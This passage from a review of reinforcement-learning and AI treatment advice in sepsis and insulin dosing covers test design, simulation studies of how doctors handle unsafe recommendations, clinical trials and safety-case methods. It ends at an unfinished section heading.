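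A fair test would compare the clinician policy, the learned policy and the combined policy on the same new patients, with the same states, treatments, rewards and evaluation method. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) is a useful example of test design, although it studies repeated text in clinical notes. For each of four ways of representing the patient, it trains one policy to imitate clinicians and another with conservative Q-learning. The patients, treatments and reward stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between representations. Adding a policy trained without the conservative penalty would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of learning from outcomes.

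Tests of a gate need a further control. If the gate follows the clinicians for 80% of patients and the learned policy for the other 20%, researchers should compare it with a rule that assigns patients at random in the same proportions. If the gate does no better than the random rule, its choice of patients has added nothing, and any improvement over the learned policy comes from using that policy less often.

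Several studies make part of this comparison. Peng and colleagues compared their gate with its two component policies and with physicians, and WD3QNE was tested with and without its clinician component. Wang and colleagues compared imitation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two for prescribing drugs, and Yan and colleagues removed the limits from their sepsis policy one at a time. In each case the combined version had the best estimated result or close to it. These results give some support to combining, but they don't prove that it improves care, because the estimates have the weaknesses described above.

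The learned policy alone is the hardest to assess because it differs most from the treatments in the records. In the example with 6,000 patients, about 2,090 records might support the combined policy and only six the learned policy, so an apparent advantage for the combined policy could be due to chance. The error can also favor the learned policy, because fitted Q-evaluation may overrate rare treatments.

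Researchers can make the comparison more reliable by focusing on decisions where the combined policy differs from clinicians and many patients received each treatment. Lee and colleagues' diuretic study did this for two patient states. Reporting each policy's effective sample size would show how much evidence supports its result. Adding policies that never treat or that choose at random to the comparison would help reveal a biased evaluation.

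Another check is to apply off-policy evaluation to the estimated clinician policy, whose value should be close to the outcomes patients actually had. If it isn't, either the estimate of clinicians' behaviour or the evaluation is wrong. However, a clinician policy fitted to misaligned records could still pass, because it could reproduce those records accurately while pairing treatments with the wrong readings.

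## Do clinicians correct harmful recommendations in experiments?

Past records can't show how doctors would respond to a system's advice, so researchers have tested this with written cases and simulated patients. Some experiments measure whether doctors reject bad advice, while others measure whether they decide better with advice than without it.

When doctors reject bad advice, they limit the harm a system can do, but this cannot improve on unaided care. In the three-dose example, if the system always advised the high dose and doctors rejected it 83% of the time, survival would be 0.790, slightly below the 0.800 they achieve unaided. Any improvement must come from good advice that doctors accept, or from advice that makes them reconsider their own decisions.

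### Stopping unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin played the patient, a researcher played the bedside nurse, and the room had a working monitor and a paper chart. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of the vasopressor norepinephrine, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

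The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, with a safe and an unsafe version for each patient. The unsafe versions were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust. The doctors believed that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

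The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would reject the advice. The earlier preprint, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), reported the rise from 83% to 92% as significant (p = 0.027), but in the published version it is not significant (p = 0.08).

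Doctors wanted a second opinion more often after seeing an unsafe recommendation (57% of cases) than before seeing any recommendation (40%). Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care wanted one 70% of the time, compared with 28% for their seniors. A second opinion is useful protection only if a senior colleague is available before the patient needs the dose.

Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. For one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%.

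The 83% probably overstates how well doctors would catch errors in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme definition of unsafe advice may have made it easier to spot. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. On a real ward, unsafe advice might be much rarer and doctors less alert to it.

Because unsafe recommendations are rare, most of the recommendations that doctors reject could be safe. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would reject about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations in every thousand and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Rejecting a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own choice is just as good, but the patient loses a benefit when the system's choice was better.

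The three-dose example shows how the two rates combine. Suppose the system recommends the medium dose, which is best, to a share g of patients and the harmful high dose to the rest. Doctors accept 71% of the good advice and 17% of the bad, and otherwise treat as usual. Survival is

$$0.800+0.71\times0.020\,g-0.17\times0.060\,(1-g)$$

| Share of good advice | Doctors filter the advice | Doctors follow all advice |
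|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.802 | 0.780 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| 95% | 0.813 | 0.816 |

If doctors filter its advice, the system improves on usual care once 42% of that advice is good, compared with 75% without filtering. When about 90% or more of the advice is good, doctors would do better to follow all of it, because rejecting good advice then does more harm than catching bad advice prevents. The calculation assumes that doctors prescribe whatever the system recommends unless they reject it, but the simulation suggests their behaviour is less clear-cut.

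### Advice that doctors reject can still change the dose

Doctors in the simulation changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A shift of 0.08 is as large as the AI Clinician's lowest nonzero dose band. A doctor may therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose but still prescribe differently after seeing it.

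Unsafe advice was further from what doctors would normally give, so they had more room to shift their dose. Festor and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each doctor's shift towards the recommendation by the original gap. The resulting share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which could have corrected some of the shift.

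An earlier experiment by the same group measured how a real learned policy influenced doctors' prescriptions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients from MIMIC-III on a computer. The doctors saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation.

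| Added information | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

In effect, some doctors in the experiment saw the clinician policy and others saw the learned policy. Only the learned policy shifted doses significantly. However, the two policies suggested different doses, so the result doesn't show that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues.

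Doctors' prescriptions also became more varied when the suggested dose was higher than the doctors would otherwise have given, and more alike when it was lower. A system that often recommends more vasopressor, as the AI Clinician does, could therefore widen the differences between doctors.

The experiment measured how much doses changed, but not whether patients would have been better off. Ji and colleagues had shown that some of the AI Clinician's vasopressor advice was based on only a few recorded patients, so a shift towards its recommendations could make treatment worse.

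### Explanations and attention

In the prescribing experiment, adding an explanation to the recommendation shifted doses no further than the recommendation alone. An explanation might help doctors recognise bad advice by showing how the system arrived at it. This one listed the five readings that contributed most to placing the patient in one of the AI Clinician's 750 states. Some doctors commented that these readings made little physiological sense.

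Doctors in the simulation received fuller explanations. The screen showed how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the most important readings, and the past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. Every doctor saw all four for every patient, so the study can't show whether doctors would have caught fewer errors without them.

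Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, examined where the doctors looked. The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The doctors also did not look significantly more after unsafe advice at the chart or the monitor, which they might have checked to find out what was wrong with the advice.

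This isn't strong evidence that explanations are useless, because the unsafe doses in the simulation were so extreme that a doctor would hardly need an explanation to spot them. A harder test would use a dose that looks reasonable but is wrong for the patient.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a study of depression treatment, came closer to such a test. It paired written cases with a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none, and varied the explanation. Five experts in drug treatment for mental illness had rated the antidepressants for each case, and the incorrect recommendation was one of those they rated lowest. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor advice. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice on a skin problem.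 These results suggest that the high rate at which clinicians caught errors in the Imperial simulation may not hold for less obvious errors.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians each thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients, first without advice and then with it. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston records, and chose moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians most often did.

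| Response to advice | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without letting the advice change it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took part of the advice, such as one of the two drugs, and changed or delayed the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

With advice, clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the AI Clinician in about 42% of decisions. Without it, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Advice also reduced full agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made unaided, from 63% to 50%. But of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully followed the AI Clinician, and the other 30 matched neither. The differences between decisions with and without advice were not statistically significant, and nobody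 knows which treatments were best, but the results show why testing the two policies separately isn't enough.

Accepting only part of the advice can be sensible. One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet showed that when treatments depend on each other, accepting part of a plan can be worse than accepting or rejecting all of it.

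The clinicians' reasons for rejecting advice would not reliably separate good recommendations from bad ones. Eight expected the system to follow guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors in patients with low blood pressure. Rejecting advice that departs from them would stop some dangerous recommendations, but also any that improved on the guidelines. Others objected to the size of the fluid doses, and one compared 75 mL over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

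Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. These tests could be a better safeguard than comparing the advice with usual practice, because they provide new information about the patient. The experiment didn't allow them, so the clinicians may have been less able to correct the advice than they would be on a ward.

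Clinicians' stated opinions of a system are a poor guide to how they use it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when its advice came with an explanation of which readings mattered than when they saw only text. They also reported a larger boost to their confidence, but they followed the advice no more often. Clinicians always saw the text-only advice first, so growing familiarity may partly explain the higher ratings. In the Imperial prescribing study, neither doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of the explanations predicted how closely they followed the AI's doses. In the eye-tracking study, the explanations that doctors rated most useful were not the ones they looked at most.

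These findings suggest that a hospital shouldn't take approving survey responses as evidence that doctors are using a system well. However, none of them directly test whether doctors' stated trust rises and falls with the quality of the advice.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked beyond single recommendations and tested eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done, with six intensive care teams and 25 physicians. Some information helped physicians resolve contradictory signs, and some led them to consider other treatments. Physicians valued information that added to what they already knew. The researchers noted that conventional systems may be least useful in straightforward cases, where they are most accurate, and may not help in the difficult cases where doctors want help.

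### A system that does worse in complex cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team then tested whether advice could improve decisions in difficult cases. The advice came from a model that ranks treatments by predicted mortality. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in MIMIC-IV, divides them among twelve combinations of fluid, diuretics and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

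This is not reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't account for how today's treatment will affect later decisions. A drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients can also look more dangerous than it is, and a combination that few similar patients received can look safe by chance. The experiment is therefore more informative about how doctors handle imperfect advice than about how good reinforcement-learning advice is.

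Sivaraman and colleagues first evaluated the model on 6,928 past patients using weighted importance sampling. A positive number in the table means the model's advice had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions.

| Patients | Estimated difference from clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
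| Very different treatments all plausible | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Many treatments plausible | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

The model's estimated advantage was significantly smaller for patients with many abnormal results or very different plausible treatments than for other patients. It was also smaller for patients with many plausible treatments, but not significantly so, and it was almost unchanged for those with high SOFA scores. The model therefore seems to perform less well when cases are ambiguous, more than when illness is severe. The intervals for all four groups include zero, so the results don't establish that the model's advice was worse than clinicians' decisions.

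The overall advantage seems implausibly large. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with much smaller rewards for changes in SOFA score. If the difference of 2.97 came entirely from survival, about ten more patients per hundred would survive, a very large effect for changes in fluid and vasopressor treatment.

### Do doctors decide better with the advice?

For their preregistered experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote six complex cases based on real patients. One was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia, falling blood pressure and worsening lungs, whom more fluid could harm. Five critical care specialists, who did not see the model's advice, rated each possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted a treatment as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

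The analysis covered 228 American critical care physicians, who each treated four to six of the patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

| Form of advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
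|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation clearly did better (56.3%) than they would have done by following it every time (31.8%). This doesn't show that the advice helped, because physicians without advice also did much better than the model (47.1%). At most 9.2 of the 24.5 percentage points could be a benefit of seeing the recommendation.

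That benefit is uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, no form of advice differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The single recommendation did lead to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid. This is surprising, because lists and warnings are meant to leave doctors more room for their own judgement.

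The results depend on the choice of analysis. Sivaraman and colleagues had planned to compare the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the single recommendation still did better than showing options to avoid, but only narrowly (p = 0.049), and again did not differ significantly from no advice. Another analysis, which counted any "good enough" treatment as a success and adjusted for the quality of the advice, favoured the single recommendation over no advice (p = 0.008). But one favourable result among several analyses is weak evidence that the recommendation helps.

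The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard. A recommendation from the model that was better than the specialists realised would count as a mistake. Physicians could choose conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond, but the model couldn't recommend them. Its recommendation was therefore bound to count as wrong whenever the specialists preferred such a plan.

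### Adapting poor advice, and relying on it

To see how physicians used the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid and diuretics along one axis and vasopressors along the other. They called a choice adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and differed by one step on the other. For example, if the model recommended no fluid and no vasopressor, giving no fluid but one vasopressor would be adjacent.

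When physicians saw a single poor recommendation, they chose a treatment adjacent to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When the recommendation was good, they chose an adjacent treatment 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. Physicians therefore seemed to adjust poor recommendations more often than good ones, usually by keeping the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor plan. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

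This may be a real benefit of combining a doctor's judgement with a system's advice, but the evidence is limited. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, the increase in adjacent choices under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), and there were only six cases. If the best treatment happened to be next to the poor recommendation in some of them, a small adjustment would often lead to the right answer. In other cases, the best treatment might be several steps away, and a small adjustment would still be wrong.

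Physicians also followed poor advice. When shown a single recommendation, they chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Offering several treatments did not prevent this. When the list was poor, showing it raised the share choosing a listed treatment from 1.8% to 17.8%.

Showing physicians options to avoid led to the opposite error. When the model wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Correct warnings could prevent few harmful choices, because few physicians chose the dangerous treatments even without a warning. Any warning system has this limit, since it can help only by flagging harmful treatments that doctors would otherwise give.

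Physicians' comments suggest why a single recommendation might work better. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. One said it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated when the options contradicted each other, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would prefer to know what to do. Physicians made better decisions with one format than with another, but their usability ratings for the three formats did not differ significantly.

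If a single recommendation helps mainly by making physicians reconsider, a prompt to reassess the patient might work just as well. The experiment didn't test such a prompt, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from the model's training on data from past patients.

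## What happened when such systems were used on patients?

Studies on patients are much rarer than tests on records or simulated cases. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports only 86 randomised evaluations of machine-learning systems in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024. Two hospital studies of the AI Clinician in sepsis are registered, but neither has published results. Research on supervised insulin dosing has gone further, perhaps because a glucose reading shows within hours whether a dose was about right.

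### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

Imperial College London planned to bring the AI Clinician to patients in two steps. The college's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes the design of the first study, XP1, which used shadow mode at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. The software was to compute fluid and vasopressor doses from current patients' records without showing the doses to the doctors on duty. Instead, off-duty senior doctors gave the doses they would choose before and after seeing the AI Clinician's, and rated its doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

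The second study, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) gives a planned enrolment of 64, doctors and patients combined. Each doctor would see a recommended dose, judge whether it was appropriate, too high or too low, and say whether it would change the prescription. The doctor would also say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically, as in the Imperial simulation. The system would only display doses, so doctors could reject any of them.

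A search of the web and PubMed in October 2026 found no published results from either study. One copy of the registry entry for XP1 still lists it as recruiting, although the entry for XP2 describes XP1 in the past tense. Imperial College London planned to finish XP2 by the end of June 2023, but a copy of the registry from June 2026 shows no update since February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. It is therefore unclear whether any doctor has treated a patient while the AI Clinician's advice was on the screen.

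Results from these studies would not show whether the advice helps patients, because neither study has a comparison group. Imperial intended XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial. According to an estimate in the XP1 entry, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a tenth. If a fifth of patients die under usual care, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

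Both studies also excluded patients who were not to receive full treatment or were not expected to survive 24 hours. This is sensible for a first test, but it leaves out many dying patients. Ren and Liao fear that, for such patients, a system may copy the withdrawal of treatment.

Other studies have not used these systems to treat patients. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight doctors and nurses at Imperial's hospitals, using one past case to see how they responded to the AI Clinician's doses. A newly qualified doctor would follow the system at night only if its advice seemed sensible and agreed with their own view, which would leave the system little room to improve care. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a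 test of whether clinicians can tell AI-generated treatment plans from human ones. Being unable to tell them apart would not show that the AI-generated plans are better for patients.

### Reinforcement learning for insulin

Doctors have used one learned policy, RL-DITR, to treat patients in hospital with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. (They are a different team from the designers of SRL-RNN.) One part of the system, the patient model, predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other part, the policy, chooses doses and learns from both recorded outcomes and the patient model's predictions. Its training minimises

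$$L=L_{\text{recorded}}+\varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}}+\varepsilon_2 L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first two terms favour doses that lead to good glucose control in the records and in simulation. The third is an imitation term, like the one in SRL-RNN. Clinicians therefore influence RL-DITR during training, and a doctor also accepts or rejects its recommendations at the bedside.

The imitation term is useful because the patient model is imprecise. Its predictions differed from measured glucose by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L, about the width of the target range before meals (5.6 to 7.8 mmol/L). A policy trained only on simulated patients could learn doses that work in the model but not in people.

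In 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital used RL-DITR to treat 16 patients for up to five days. The doctor in charge reviewed the dosing twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

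None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a glucose level below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help. With so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The improvement in glucose is weak evidence for RL-DITR because the trial had no comparison group. These patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and their doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. Mean glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues had assumed, from earlier studies and the hospital's own patients, that clinicians' adjustments would lower it by about the same amount from a starting level of 11 mmol/L.

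Doctors became more willing to accept the advice as they used it. In an earlier study of 20 patients, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the system's plans in two rounds at least two weeks apart. They adopted 77.5% in the second round, more than in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. However, doctors can come to trust a system without its advice improving, and may then check it less carefully.

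### A randomised trial of a system that isn't reinforcement learning

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to one of two groups for five days. In one group, a system called iNCDSS recommended insulin doses, which a doctor reviewed on the morning round. In the other, endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses.

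This trial tested iNCDSS, a system that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built with XGBoost and described in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. The system learns to predict doses from past examples without estimating their long-term value, so it is closer to an estimated clinician policy than to a learned policy. The trial is easy to mistake for a test of reinforcement learning because several of the same researchers worked on RL-DITR.

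The same caution applies to other insulin trials. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 systematic review of randomised trials, notes that the term "AI-assisted" covers many different methods. Another review, *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, describes a six-month trial by Nimri and colleagues in 108 young people with type 1 diabetes. The automated advice was no worse than physicians' dosing, but the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm.

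In the Chinese trial, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with iNCDSS and 73.6% with senior doctors alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the doctors if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points, which it did. At the lower end of the interval, patients with iNCDSS would spend about 39 minutes less in range each day. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, and time spent between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L was similar, at 3.3% with iNCDSS and 3.1% with doctors alone.

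This study directly compares a combination with clinicians alone. But doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the result mainly shows that the system's own doses were about as good as those of senior doctors. To find out what supervision added, researchers would need a third group that received the system's doses without review.

The insulin studies also provide no evidence that reinforcement learning improves on imitation. When Chen and colleagues first tried iNCDSS on 23 patients, median glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over about a week, and doctors accepted 97.8% of the doses. Glucose fell more than it did with RL-DITR, but the iNCDSS test lasted longer and neither test had a comparison group.

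### Dosing advice that nurses could overrule

A much larger trial tested LOGIC-Insulin, a program that advises intensive-care nurses on how much insulin to give and when to measure glucose next. Its designers based it on guidelines from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and added a mathematical model that adapts to each patient. The nurse must confirm every recommendation and can overrule it.

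In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2017), Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,550 patients at three Belgian and Dutch hospitals to nurses who received this advice or nurses who followed local guidelines without it.

| | With LOGIC-Insulin | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in target range | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| Patients with any reading below 3.9 mmol/L | 19.2% | 22.4% |
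| Patients with any reading below 2.2 mmol/L | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Average time between measurements | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |

The increase in time in range is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may have come from measuring glucose more often, since nurses using the program checked it about ten times a day instead of eight. A hospital that adopted the program would have to find time for the extra checks.

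The evidence on harm is less certain. Seven patients had severe hypoglycaemia with the program and nine without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 13 fewer to 7 more patients per thousand with the program. New infections, length of hospital stay and deaths within 90 days did not differ between the groups.

The effect also varied between hospitals. The program improved a penalty score for glucose readings outside the target range by 3.6 points in Leuven, 10.1 in Hasselt and 15.1 in Amsterdam. Without the program, nurses in Leuven already kept average glucose within the range, while the average was above it in the other two hospitals. Despite the better control, mild hypoglycaemia became more common in Hasselt with the program, whereas it became less common in Leuven.

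Keeping patients closer to a target helps them only if the target is right. Dubois and colleagues note that in NICE-SUGAR, an earlier multicentre trial, intensive glucose control increased mortality. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* is the protocol for a later trial that uses LOGIC-Insulin to keep patients within a low target range. That trial was designed to test the target, so its results can't isolate the effect of LOGIC-Insulin's advice.

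### Counting harmful advice

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large trial of advice with full clinician autonomy, which enrolled over 9,600 patients in Kenya. Experts rated clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when a language model advised them. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the advice and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for clinician and clinic.

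| Study | Compared with clinicians alone? | How researchers assessed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, XP1 and XP2 | No | Planned ratings of doses by doctors |
| RL-DITR | No | Share of recommendations adopted |
| iNCDSS | Yes | Share of recommendations adopted |
| LOGIC-Insulin | Yes | Overrules, classed by size of dose change |
| Language model in Kenya | Yes | Expert ratings of 1,000 pieces of advice |

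The insulin trials measured harm to patients directly, as low glucose. Only the Kenyan trial reported how often independent experts considered the advice unsafe. Doctors may catch unsafe advice before it harms patients, so a hospital that looked only at outcomes could wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

Counting rejections isn't a reliable way to measure harmful advice either. In the Imperial simulation, doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations. At that rate, doctors in the iNCDSS trial would have rejected about 220 of the 760 recommendations even if all had been safe, but they adopted all but eight. The system imitates doctors, so its doses may have been close to what they would have prescribed anyway. The doctors may also have stopped checking closely. An independent review of the recommended doses would help distinguish these explanations.

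In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the language model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning about what the clinician had recorded. They judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases, neutral in 40, and safe or mostly safe in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these responses were to advice rated safe or mostly safe, since only 82 cases had neutral or unsafe advice. In this sample, clinicians seem to have ignored or only partly followed good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The share of unsafe advice may differ in cases that didn't trigger a red alert.

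None of these trials randomly assigned patients to a treatment policy produced by reinforcement learning. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports a 2024 trial in which reinforcement learning chose text messages to encourage people with diabetes to take their medication. A poorly chosen message is unlikely to do much harm, so the trial provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can choose drug doses safely.

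Harmful advice would be harder to count in a sepsis trial than in an insulin trial. A glucose reading can show within hours that an insulin dose was too high, but no single reading shows that a patient received too much fluid or vasopressor. Researchers would have to either enrol enough patients to detect a difference in deaths or ask experts to judge the recommended doses, and experts often disagree about the right dose.

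## How is the safety case for a combined system made?

Before a large trial can show how a treatment system affects patients, hospitals have to decide whether it is safe enough to use. In other industries, engineers justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Britain, developers must produce one in defence, nuclear power and the railways, as Jia, Lawton and colleagues note in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021).

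### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a system will not increase harmful jumps in vasopressor dose in a particular intensive care unit. The evidence might be a count of such jumps in the system's recommendations for past patients. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to cover why the count should hold for future patients and what happens between a recommendation and a dose. Even a count of zero wouldn't show how doctors' own orders change once they see the advice.

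Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, and often draw the result as a tree. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress that the claims hold only in the stated context. A safety case that assumes that experienced specialists review the advice doesn't cover a night shift when a newly qualified doctor reviews it alone.

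Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages. Developers work through them while they build the system and return to earlier stages when a test exposes a problem. The sepsis examples in the table are illustrations.

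| Stage | Task | Example for sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the software must meet | Advice must not contribute to sudden drops in blood pressure |
| Requirements | Make them measurable | Recommend a jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose for at most 3% of patients |
| Data | Choose suitable records | Pair each set of readings with the treatment that followed it |
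| Learning | Train the model | Penalise hazardous doses |
| Verification | Test it on new data | Count hazardous recommendations for patients not used in training |
| Deployment | Test it within the working system | Run it in shadow mode, then study how doctors respond |

Hawkins and colleagues wrote their guidance mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. They suggest that it may also be useful for reinforcement learning, particularly the parts on requirements and data. Verification is harder for sepsis treatment, where nobody knows the right answers.

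AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so it leaves much of the clinician's role to the safety case for the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, a companion method that covers a system within its environment. Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to consider human oversight, including automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions), when they set requirements for the software. They also accept that backup elsewhere in the system may reduce what developers have to prove about the software. If developers count the clinician as backup and overestimate how many errors clinicians catch, they will set the software's requirements too low.

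### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

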